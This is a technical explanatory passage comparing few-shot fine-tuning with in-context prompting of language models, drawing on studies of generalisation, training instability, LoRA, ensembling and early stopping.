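A small fine-tuned model and a large prompted one differ in size, pretraining text and often architecture, as well as in how they use the examples. When ALBERT matches GPT-3, fine-tuning may be the better method, or ALBERT may be the better model for SuperGLUE. GPT-2, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 20 points lower than ALBERT, so the choice of model can greatly affect the score. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers have to prompt and fine-tune the same model with the same examples.

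### Sixteen examples at seven sizes

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared fine-tuning and prompting at equal size, using seven OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. They were responding to studies that had compared fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with prompted GPT-3, a model 500 times its size, and concluded that prompting copes better with unfamiliar data.

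Mosbach and colleagues gave each model 16 examples from RTE or MNLI, either as demonstrations or as training data for template-based fine-tuning. They repeated this with ten draws of examples, then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, such as "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that has learned to predict that the first sentence implies the second whenever their words match will get pairs like this wrong. The table shows fine-tuning's lead on HANS in points, with a minus sign where prompting is ahead.

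| Parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | 1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

The near-ties between the two methods on small models mean little, because the smallest models did poorly on HANS with either method. Fine-tuning scores higher than prompting at 6.7 billion parameters but loses its lead at 30 billion. With RTE examples, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model scores 11 points higher on HANS than the prompted 6.7-billion one, while the fine-tuned 30-billion model scores 5 points lower than the fine-tuned 13-billion one.

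Comparing models of different sizes can be misleading. In the same results, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beats the fine-tuned 350-million-parameter model by 9 points, so someone who tested only those two would conclude that prompting generalises better.

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also wins at 30 billion parameters, but their main results use the snapshot of each training run that scored best on HANS itself, which favours fine-tuning. The table above uses the snapshot that scored best on the original task, and the two methods are about level at that size. Their broader conclusion, that the two methods generalise similarly and both vary a great deal, is safer. They repeated the RTE test with five Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuning led by 2 to 8 points at four of the sizes and tied at the fifth.

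Neither method was reliable with 16 examples. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7% on RTE's own questions, where guessing gets about 50%. On a third task, recognising duplicate questions, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer.

### From 30 examples to 150

With more examples, the two methods differ in accuracy. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which were difficult for the models of 2022. One task gives a list of steps and turns and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. The prompts contained questions and answers but no instructions. The researchers also tried a combined method, in which they fine-tuned the model on inputs that contained demonstrations and kept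 demonstrations in the prompt afterwards. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. For most tasks, "150" means all the examples left after the researchers set aside 100 for testing.

| Method | Examples | 2 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| Prompting | 30 | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| Combined | 30 | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 150 | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
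| Prompting | 150 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Combined | 150 | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

Increasing the number of examples from 30 to 150 doesn't improve prompting at any model size, even though Bornschein and colleagues report prompting's best result across several numbers of demonstrations. Fine-tuning gains 10 to 23 points. For the same model, fine-tuning therefore overtakes prompting somewhere between 30 and 150 examples on these tasks.

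Fine-tuning may overtake prompting at closer to 30 examples than the table suggests. Bornschein and colleagues updated all the weights for those results, but when they used LoRA on the 9-billion-parameter model, its accuracy with 30 examples rose from 52.8% to 59.1%, slightly above prompting. On 11 simpler classification tasks with 50 to 100 examples each, fine-tuning and prompting were nearly level. Fine-tuning led by about 3 points at 2 billion parameters and trailed by 1 at 9 billion, and the two differed by 0.1 at 27 billion.

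Fine-tuning beats prompting by the widest margin when the model can't rely much on what it learned in pretraining. In one test, the model receives a string of 20 zeros and ones and has to state the running parity, "Even" or "Odd", at every digit. When prompted with 300 demonstrations, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma got barely 2% of strings fully correct. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples it got all of them right, and the combined method needed only about 30. Prompting also did badly, and fine-tuning much better, when Bornschein and colleagues flipped the labels in the walking task.

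By contrast, fine-tuning slightly lowered the quality of translations from Kurdish and Bemba into English, with or without demonstrations in the training inputs. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the model already translates into English about as well as it can, and that a few hundred sentence pairs harm this ability more than they improve it. On multi-step arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task, no method helped, and accuracy stayed below 6% at every size.

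### Demonstrations in the training inputs

The combined method scored highest in every column of the table. With 150 examples, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma reached 78.7%, compared with 64.2% for the prompted 27-billion-parameter version and 76.6% for Google's much stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro, also prompted.

The idea goes back to 2020. Besides searching for templates, LM-BFF adds one solved example per class to each training input, so the review from the first section might become:

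```
No reason to watch it. It was ___. A warm and very funny film. It was great. The plot never gets going. It was terrible.
```

Gao and colleagues thought that a small model could hardly learn from the long inputs used with GPT-3, which joined up to 32 random examples. They therefore used one example per class, repeatedly drew new ones, and preferred examples similar to the input so that the model had a close comparison.

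Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, used demonstrations in training to make a model better at being prompted. Each training step picks one of many tasks, puts 16 solved examples and a question from it into a single input, and trains the model to give the right answer. After this the weights stay fixed, and a user with a new task only supplies 16 demonstrations. This makes MetaICL close to instruction tuning, with examples in place of instructions.

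They trained GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million parameters, on 61 tasks with plenty of data and tested it on 26 others with little. Each test task had 16 examples in total, and they repeated the draw five times. The scores are averages over tasks, using macro-F1 for classification and accuracy for the rest. The last column averages the scores from each task's worst draw.

| Method (GPT-2 Large, 16 examples) | Average | Worst draw |
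|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 38.2 | 35.3 |
| Prompting, reversed | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the 16 examples | 46.4 | 40.0 |
| MetaICL | 43.3 | 41.7 |
| MetaICL, reversed | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| Training on the other tasks, then fine-tuning | 52.0 | 47.9 |

"Reversed" means that the model computes how probable the text would be after each label and chooses the label that makes the text most probable, instead of predicting the label from the text. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule implies that a perfect model would choose the same label either way, but for GPT-2 the reversed version works much better.

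At equal size, fine-tuning beats ordinary prompting by 8 points, but a model trained to use demonstrations scores higher than fine-tuning without changing any weights for the new task. The trained model's scores also depend less on which examples are drawn. Its reversed version roughly matched GPT-J, which has nearly eight times as many parameters and scored 48.6 with reversed prompting. Fine-tuning still scored 3 points higher than the reversed version when the fine-tuned model had first trained on the other tasks.

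MetaICL transfers less well to unfamiliar kinds of task. When Min, Lewis and colleagues removed paraphrase recognition from the training tasks and tested on it, plain MetaICL got a macro-F1 of 33.1, no better than prompting. It may have been giving the same answer every time, which would score about 33 on a balanced two-class task. The reversed version scored 52.2 and fine-tuning 54.7.

Bornschein and colleagues applied the method to a single task. Each training input contains several solved examples of that task, and the loss covers every answer, so an input with five demonstrations gives the model six answers to learn from. At test time the model again receives demonstrations from the training set.

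Part of the benefit probably comes from showing the model the answer format. Plain fine-tuning has to teach this format by changing the model's weights, but the model can see it in a single demonstration. Hyperbaton, a BIG-Bench Hard task, asks which of two sentences puts its adjectives in the natural order, so guessing gets 50%. Bornschein and colleagues measured accuracy on each new example before the model trained on it, a procedure called forward validation. The plainly fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma averaged 1.4% on Hyperbaton, compared with 85.2% with demonstrations in the input. A score as far below chance as 1.4% suggests that the model was mostly not giving valid answers. In a test on eight tasks, going from no demonstrations to one also brought the largest gain. Increasing the number to about five helped a little more, after which accuracy levelled off or fell.

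Variety in the training inputs may also help. Pairing each of thirty examples with five of the others as demonstrations can produce more than 3.5 million different inputs, even if order doesn't count, so the model rarely trains on the same one twice. That should make overfitting harder, though Bornschein and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

With the combined method, a user has to train a model for each task and still send demonstrations with every question, though fewer than for prompting. Bornschein and colleagues also tested it on Qwen3. On a task of judging whether statements about sports are plausible, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 58% with 100 examples, against 47% for a prompted 30-billion-parameter model. This is weaker evidence than the Gemma results, because the task has two possible answers and neither score is far from the 50% expected from guessing.

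Demonstrations add much less once labels are plentiful. Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, fine-tuned five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to find and classify phrases in a text, such as the names of people and places. With about 14,000 training sentences for names, fine-tuned Mistral-7B scored 93.3 without demonstrations and 93.5 with ten. Its instruction-tuned version, prompted with ten demonstrations but not fine-tuned on the task, scored 54.6. On a harder dataset with 670 training sentences, ten demonstrations raised the fine-tuned model's score from 32.7 to 37.7. On a task with 27 classes, where the instructions and examples made the inputs very long, ten demonstrations lowered the score from 83.9 to 70.4. Training worked best when the loss covered all the answers in the input, as in Bornschein and colleagues'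 method, and worst when it covered every token.

### Which demonstrations to train on

Gao and colleagues trained on demonstrations similar to the input, and Bornschein and colleagues trained on random ones. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found that this choice determines what the model can do with demonstrations later. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate from English into four languages, write database queries and turn requests into structured commands. Then they varied how closely the demonstrations in the prompt resembled the question.

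A model trained with random demonstrations in its prompts learned to ignore them. Its accuracy was nearly the same whether the prompt contained unrelated examples or a close match, and with a close match it did worse than a model fine-tuned without any demonstrations. Random examples seldom help with the question, so training does little to make the model use them. At intervals during training, the researchers added a paraphrase of each question, with its correct answer, to the demonstrations. The model's outputs resembled that answer less and less as training went on.

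Training on the most similar examples had the opposite weakness. The model used close matches well but usually did worse on questions that had none. It was also somewhat more likely to copy answers from the demonstrations. Malu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the demonstrations. A model that had learned to match questions would give the answer now paired with the paraphrase, while a copying model would often give one of the others.

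Their own recipe uses some training inputs with only random demonstrations, some with the most similar ones, and some with one similar example among random ones. In a fraction of the inputs, it also replaces a demonstration with a paraphrase of the question and its answer. The resulting model was among the best at every level of similarity.

Bornschein and colleagues wouldn't have noticed the loss, because they also used random demonstrations at test time. The choice may matter less with a few dozen labels. Training on similar examples did no harm on the database task, which had a small pool of examples, because even the closest ones were often not very similar. The choice matters more to someone who plans to keep adding new examples to the prompt after training.

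Plain fine-tuning can weaken this ability too. In Malu and colleagues' translation tests, the untuned model made better use of close matches than the model fine-tuned without demonstrations. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026), a theoretical analysis of simplified attention networks, cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning improved zero-shot performance on one task but made the model worse at learning from demonstrations. The paper's main concern is new tasks that differ from the one used in fine-tuning.

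### What carries over to new cases

An average score can obscure what a model has learned from its examples. To examine this more closely, researchers have used patterns, rules and facts that can't have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used invented languages whose "words" are strings of symbols. In one, a grammar builds strings by joining short blocks, such as 31 or 123, 65 or 645, and 987 or 87, in prescribed orders. They gave 18 models (0.5 to 13 billion parameters) between 1 and 1,024 correct strings, either in the prompt or as training data. They measured how well each model's probabilities separated new correct strings from strings with a single error, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

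Among models of about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning usually did better than prompting with the same number of strings, and its lead grew as the number of strings increased. Three models, including Mistral-7B, came close to their fine-tuned versions when prompted. With 512 training strings, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99, whatever its size. Prompted models varied far more, with family averages ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5 when given up to 32 strings.

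Model size affected results with prompting but not with fine-tuning. Even with prompting, larger models did not always do better, since Mistral-7B beat the 12-billion-parameter Mistral. Prompting results also depended on the symbols used to write the grammar. When Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammar in tokens that rarely occur in pretraining text, prompted Qwen2.5-7B did worst, while fine-tuning was barely affected.

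Fine-tuning lost its lead when the language changed. Ghosh and colleagues altered one to five grammar rules and tested the models on the altered languages without new examples. The two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language with one changed rule. Despite this tie, the researchers recommend prompting for unfamiliar data because it leaves the model's general abilities intact. On MNLI they found, like Mosbach and colleagues, that fine-tuning generalises better. They think the models may have seen those questions in pretraining.

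They also argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair. Some that favoured fine-tuning used unequal model sizes or numbers of examples. Some that favoured prompting fine-tuned for only one to five passes through the data, whereas Ghosh and colleagues trained for up to 50 and used the model from the best pass.

A small model can learn a rule perfectly and still apply it where it is wrong. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) tested the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 5,760 questions about directions. In one question, someone walks south along the east shore of a lake, and the model must give the direction of the lake. The answer is west, whereas for someone on the east shore of an island, the sea is to the east.

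The frozen model got 4.4% right with no examples, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions, mostly because it repeated a direction from the question. It got 11.4% right with 16 demonstrations and 20% with 400, which took up about 14,000 tokens. The fine-tuned model got everything right, but it had trained on about 78% of the questions, roughly 4,500. This shows that a model of this size can learn the task, but not that fine-tuning makes better use of the same number of examples.

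Another test by Andreakis and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison. They took examples only from the 960 lake questions of the simplest form and tested the model on the other five forms. The fine-tuned model got 58.7% right, compared with 12.8% when the prompt held 400 of these questions. The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on the three forms that follow the same rule as the examples, including one about a road and one about a bandstand in a park. It scored zero on both island forms because it gave the opposite direction every time. The prompted model had learned essentially no rule, and answered "south" to 3,380 of the 4,800 questions.

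Andreakis and colleagues eventually got 100% on all six forms by training on synthetic questions with different people, verbs and places. Those questions included paraphrases of the forms that had caused errors, so the result shows that the model can handle new wording but doesn't show whether it could handle a new kind of scene.

Prompting has its clearest advantage with facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either as training data or in its prompt. One dataset describes invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The model then had to choose the name from four options, given the description.

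The model was nearly always right with the dataset in its prompt and almost never right after fine-tuning, although guessing would be right 25% of the time. Training to predict the next word makes the description more probable after the name, but not the name after the description. The fine-tuned model instead chose other celebrities, whose names had come last in some of the training examples. A frozen model with the sentence in its prompt can use it in either direction.

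The gap was smaller in other tests. In one, Lampinen and colleagues wrote 100 comparisons of invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Prompting again did better than fine-tuning. In a larger set of 2,200 documents about 110 invented categories modelled on real animals and objects, fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts, probably because other documents indirectly supported the same conclusion. When the documents gave only the larger category that a category belonged to, neither method helped much with the conclusions that follow from it.

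Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve the training data. They had a model rewrite each sentence and spell out what follows from it, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also yields "zax are shorter than trillips". In a second version, the model had the whole dataset in its prompt and wrote conclusions that link one document to the others. Fine-tuning on both the original and the added text brought accuracy on the celebrities close to that of prompting, and it beat prompting in many of the other tests.

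This takes extra computation but no new labelled examples, and afterwards the user doesn't need to send the documents with every question. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, and most of their facts involved nonsense words, which seem to lower the accuracy of prompting, so prompting might lead by more with real names.

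## What goes wrong when a model is trained on a few dozen examples?

Fine-tuning tends to need more examples than prompting to work well, partly because training on a few dozen is unreliable. The model may memorise its examples, or rely on a cue that happens to separate the classes in a small sample. Its accuracy can change by several percentage points if the user labels a different set of 32 examples. In some training runs the model never learns the task, even though other runs on the same data succeed.

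### Memorised answers and accidental cues

ALBERT has 223 million weights, and countless settings of them give the right answers on 32 labelled training examples but different answers on other inputs. The training loss measures only how well the model fits its training examples, so those examples alone can't show whether it has overfitted.

Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on a grammar task in which the model names the word that governs each word in a sentence. In "the old dog barked", for example, "dog" governs "old". With 16 training examples, the model soon got all of them right but scored near zero on new sentences. Training on 1,024 examples raised that score to only about 20%. The researchers deliberately left out common safeguards such as early stopping, so more careful training might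 have done better.

In small samples, irrelevant features often match the labels by chance. Suppose a user labels 16 good and 16 bad reviews, and a model can detect 1,000 features unrelated to quality, such as whether the review names an actor. If each feature appears in half of all reviews, it has a 0.35% chance of matching the labels on at least 24 of the 32 reviews, and the same chance of mismatching them on at least 24. On average, about seven of the 1,000 features will look like useful cues. With 320 reviews, a coincidence of the same strength is practically impossible.

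Gao and colleagues limited their automatic search for label words because they expected an unrestricted search to find spurious correlations. Their search for template wording still produced some odd results. For example, the top template for SNLI puts the word "no" after the gap for every pair of sentences, even when the second sentence follows from the first.

If a cue holds throughout a source, collecting more examples from that source does not remove it. The small Gemma model trained on directions around lakes got every island question backwards because all its examples fit a rule that works only for lakes.

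### Which examples the user labels

Schick and Schütze trained ALBERT on three different draws of 32 examples per task. Its accuracy on RTE was 66.4% with one draw and 61.4% with the other two. Always giving the more common answer would score about 53%, so the difference between draws was more than a third of the best draw's gain over that baseline. On CB, accuracy stayed between 82.1% and 87.5%, but macro-F1 ranged from 57.4 to 84.0.

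For standard fine-tuning on CoLA, Gao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 14.3 points across draws of the training examples, so two draws will typically differ by about 16 points if the scores are roughly normally distributed. Templates reduced the spread on some tasks, such as SST-2 (from 3.8 points to 0.9), but increased it on others, such as TREC (from 2.1 to 5.1). With handwritten templates, adding demonstrations to the training inputs reduced the spread more consistently, on 13 of 16 test sets, for example from 3.7 points to 1.5 on SNLI. Part of this reduction may come from averaging, since the method combines predictions from several sets of demonstrations for each test input.

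This spread makes comparisons between methods less certain. Pecher and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning experiment 100 times, varying the labelled examples, the starting weights and the order of training. Break-even points that allowed for this variance were 100–200% higher on average than the ordinary ones. On AG News, the break-even point against few-shot prompting rose from 300 labels to 800. The spread among the fine-tuned models nearly disappeared once they trained on more than about 60% of the full dataset.

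### Runs that never learn the task

Training also involves random choices unrelated to which examples the user labels. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices, so a researcher can repeat a run exactly or change one choice at a time. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the seeds. One seed set the starting values of the 2,048 weights in the new classification head (0.0006% of the model), and the other set the order of the training examples.

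The standard deviation across runs was 6.9 points on RTE and 10.1 on CoLA, but only 0.3 on film reviews, which had 67,000 training examples. On the three smaller datasets, some runs did about as badly as always giving the most common answer. Starting weights and data order mattered about equally. The standard deviation on RTE was still 6.6 points with the starting weights fixed and 6.7 with the order fixed. If the two had independent effects of equal size, fixing either would have cut it to about 4.9, so the result seems to depend mostly on the combination. Still, one set of starting weights was the best on both RTE and CoLA and among the best three on the other two tasks.

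Two studies from 2020 found that the failed runs never fitted their training data, so they were not overfitting. Researchers had usually blamed these failures on the small number of examples, or on the model forgetting what it learned in pretraining. A model that guesses between two classes has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) showed that the training loss of failed runs on RTE stayed close to this value, whereas an overfitted model's would be near zero. The gradients in the failed models' lower layers were so small that those layers had practically stopped learning. Failed models had also lost some of their ability to fill gaps in text, but Mosbach and colleagues concluded that this was a result of the failure rather than its cause. Replacing about 10 of the 24 layers with their pretrained versions restored the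 ability.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced most of the failures to an omission in the training algorithm, Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. It moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, which makes the early steps too large. The original algorithm corrects for this by multiplying the learning rate at step *t* by

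√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

Adam's bias correction multiplies the step size by a factor of 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. BERT's developers left the correction out, and widely used software did the same. Three passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 32 take 96 steps, so without the correction every step is between three and seven times too large. Training on a large dataset soon gets past this stage, so the problem looked like an effect of small data. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on RTE without the correction, 48% of the runs scored below 55%, close to guessing.

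Mosbach and colleagues tested whether a lack of examples causes training runs to fail. They cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and trained 25 models on each. With the usual three passes over the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, only one run failed, on CoLA. The lack of examples therefore did not cause the failures, though it did make the models less accurate on new examples than those trained on the full data.

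### Longer, gentler training

Mosbach and colleagues recommend restoring Adam's correction and training for 20 passes through the data instead of three. They keep the small learning rate of 0.00002 and the warm-up, which raises the learning rate from zero over the first tenth of the steps. The table compares this recipe with BERT's original one across 25 seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

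| Task | Original recipe | Longer training with correction |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC (F1) | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA (correlation) | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

Across 450 models fine-tuned on RTE, Mosbach and colleagues found that longer training did not cause overfitting. Accuracy on new examples did not fall even when the training loss reached 0.00001. Runs with the same training loss still differed noticeably in accuracy on new examples, and they attribute the remaining spread between runs to these differences in generalization.

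Zhang and colleagues also found that longer training helps, including when they cut the datasets to 1,000 examples. On MNLI, average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 67.5%, and the standard deviation fell from 4.2 points to 1.1. On film reviews, where the model already did well, accuracy rose by only about a point. Replacing the weights in up to six of BERT's top layers with random ones worked nearly as well on MNLI, giving 66.4% without extra training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the top layers are too specialised for the pretraining task. Template-based fine-tuning keeps that task, so it can probably use this specialisation instead of having to undo it.

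These results come from training on at least 1,000 examples and may not hold for 32. In Bohnet and colleagues' grammar task, the model fitted its 16 examples perfectly but still failed on new ones, which better optimisation alone would not fix. Schick and Schütze found that standard fine-tuning of ALBERT on 32 examples gave 50.2% on RTE, no better than guessing. That score alone does not show whether the model had fitted its training examples.

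Large differences between seeds also persist in recent models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes using LoRA to fine-tune a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Changing the seed affected the results more than any change to the data or training recipe. Across three seeds, the share of outputs missing the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, though the model always reasoned in Greek. Detecting the largest effect the study measured, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and detecting one half that size would take about 40. The model is a mixture of experts, which may make it more sensitive to the seed than an ordinary model.

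### Distorted features

Fine-tuning can damage what a model learned in pretraining, even when the training run succeeds. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning of image-recognition models, which updates all the weights, with linear probing, which trains only a new head on top of the frozen model. On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those used for training (85% against 83%) but less accurate on images from a different source, such as sketches instead of photographs (59% against 66%).

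This happens because the new head and the pretrained layers change at the same time. Suppose a model predicts *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are input features, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are pretrained weights that both equal 1, and *v* is a new head that starts at zero. The right answer is *x*₁ + *x*₂, but *x*₂ is zero in every training example.

Linear probing changes only *v*, which rises to 1, after which the model predicts every input correctly. Full fine-tuning changes *v* and *b*₁ together until their product is 1. With very small steps, *v* ends at about 0.79 and *b*₁ at about 1.27. The model then fits its training examples perfectly, but *b*₂ has received no gradient and is still 1, so for an input with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 the model predicts about 0.79 instead of 1.

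Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for two-layer linear networks, where training changes the features only in directions that the training inputs cover. Thirty-two examples cover at most 32 of perhaps thousands of directions, so training on a very small set leaves most of the features unadjusted to the new head.

The proposed remedy is to train the head first with the rest of the model frozen, and then fine-tune everything. Because the head is already good when full fine-tuning begins, the pretrained features changed 10 to 100 times less in the experiments than when everything was fine-tuned from the start. The two-step method was about 1 point more accurate than full fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones. Stopping full fine-tuning early did not have the same effect, because it never matched linear probing on the unfamiliar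 images at any point during training.

Full fine-tuning did better when the pretrained features were poor or the new images were very similar to the training images. Kumar and colleagues tested only image models, so their figures do not measure the effect in language models. If the same mechanism operates there, it is another reason templates help, since the weights for "great" and "terrible" already form a good classification head before fine-tuning begins.

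### Averaging several models

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, so errors particular to one run tend to cancel out. When Gao and colleagues combined models trained with 20 automatically generated templates, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 72.7% on MNLI and from 69.1% to 73.1% on RTE. The standard deviation across draws of training examples hardly changed, from 2.3 points to 2.5 on MNLI and from 3.6 to 3.3 on RTE.

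Ensembling can't remove the effect of which examples the user labelled, because all the models learn from the same ones. ALBERT's RTE scores of 66.4% and 61.4% already came from ensembles.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute. PET's last step, distillation, replaces the ensemble with a single classifier. Schick and Schütze found that distillation also reduced the standard deviation across three training runs to almost zero.

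### Training fewer weights

Training only a few weights doesn't necessarily prevent overfitting, because even a small adapter can memorise a small dataset. The size of a LoRA adapter depends on its rank, which is the width of the narrow matrices it adds. Bohnet and colleagues trained adapters of several ranks on 8 to 128 examples, and the adapters got all of their training examples right. On new examples, adapters with a higher rank did better, up to a rank of about 8 with 128 examples.

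Results at the smallest data sizes are mixed. With 30 examples, Bornschein and colleagues got better results from LoRA than from full fine-tuning. But Bohnet and colleagues found that LoRA with standard settings failed to learn part-of-speech tagging from 1 to 16 examples, while full fine-tuning was competitive at 16. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) reports the following accuracy on film reviews, in per cent, averaged over three seeds. The LoRA variant switches the adapter to a different set of coordinates after three passes through the data.

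| Labelled examples | LoRA | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.3 | 56.7 |
| 32 | 52.6 | 60.8 |
| 64 | 64.1 | 78.6 |
| 128 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| 256 | 84.6 | 84.4 |

With 32 examples, ordinary LoRA is barely better than guessing. The variant's advantage is largest at 64 examples and disappears by 256. Since the two methods start from the same model and data, much of LoRA's weakness with few examples must come from how it trains.

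LoRA+, another variant, trains LoRA's two matrices at different speeds. It had the best average in five of 18 tests with up to 64 examples, all with 32 or fewer. With 128 or more, it gave the same answer to every input on most tasks, apparently because the shared learning rate was unsuitable. Its standard deviation across seeds was then zero, so a small spread is a good sign only if the average is also good.

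LoRA is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to the learning rate, according to research reviewed in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026). The same review describes a careful 2022 comparison on tasks with more than 1,000 examples, in which LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Earlier studies that found the two equal had often scored the model on the same data used to choose its best snapshot.

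LoRA's clearer advantage is that it damages the model's other abilities less. Bohnet and colleagues trained Gemma on 64 examples of part-of-speech tagging and then asked it factual questions. After full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy on the questions fell to zero, and the model began tagging the words of other tasks' instructions instead of following them. At a tenth of that learning rate, the model avoided the severe forgetting but did not learn to tag. With LoRA, it learned to tag and still answered the questions about as well as before. With 512 training examples, however, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% even with LoRA. This forgetting matters only if the same weights will be used for other tasks.

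### Stopping early

Early stopping can mean ending a run when its accuracy on held-out examples stops improving, or abandoning runs that start badly. The first seems less useful than it sounds, because longer training did not lower BERT's accuracy on new examples, and stopping could not undo the damage in the image models.

Stopping bad runs early limits the compute spent on failures. Dodge and colleagues found that they could often identify failing runs before the end of the first pass through the data. With enough compute for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan was to start 41 runs, check them after 30% of training, and finish only the 11 most promising. This uses as much compute as 20 full runs, since 41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20. The gains over training 20 models to completion were small but fairly consistent.

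Choosing the best run also makes the result look better than it is. The best of Dodge and colleagues' runs on RTE scored 77.3%, about seven points above published scores for the same model, but they chose and scored it on the same held-out examples. Zhang and colleagues used separate test examples and found that accuracy began to fall when they chose from too many runs. They recommend choosing from five or ten. The risk of picking a run that only looks better is greater when there are only a few dozen labeled examples to choose by.

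### Adding more data

In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding unlabelled text improved on a good template by only about one or two points. Synthetic examples can help more if they cover variation missing from the real ones, as the generated questions did for the small Gemma model that had failed on islands.

Labelled data from a related task can help more than either. Zhang and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on RTE from 69.5% to 81.8% by first training it on MNLI, a much larger dataset of the same kind. Of the earlier methods they re-examined, only this one still gave consistent gains once they had restored Adam's correction. Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values had seemed to stabilise training, but it no longer made a noticeable difference.

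### Does prompting avoid these problems?

A frozen model can't forget what it has already learned, and prompting involves no training run that could fail. Of the methods Pecher and colleagues compared, prompting without demonstrations had the lowest variance and few-shot prompting had the highest. Most of the variance in their experiments came from the random choice of examples. Fine-tuning becomes more stable with more labeled examples, but a prompt holds only a limited number of demonstrations, and accuracy often falls beyond a certain number.

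Incidental features of the demonstrations, such as their order or which label is most frequent, can also influence a frozen model's predictions. Demonstrations can make the model perform worse than it does with no examples. Gao and colleagues found that a frozen RoBERTa scored 61.9 on MRPC with no examples but 45.7 with 32 demonstrations (standard deviation 6.0 points across draws). Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemma's accuracy on difficult science questions declined with more than 16 examples, and that adding examples on ANLI, an adversarial sentence-pair task, did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

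A user can replace a bad prompt without any training, but telling a bad prompt from a good one takes labelled examples. Consistent results don't show that a prompt is good, because a model that ignores its demonstrations will give much the same answers whichever ones it receives. On SNLI, the frozen RoBERTa's accuracy varied by only 0.6 points across draws of demonstrations, compared with 4.8 for standard fine-tuning. The frozen model averaged 47.1%, slightly below the 49.5% it scored with no demonstrations.

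## How can settings be chosen without a large validation set?

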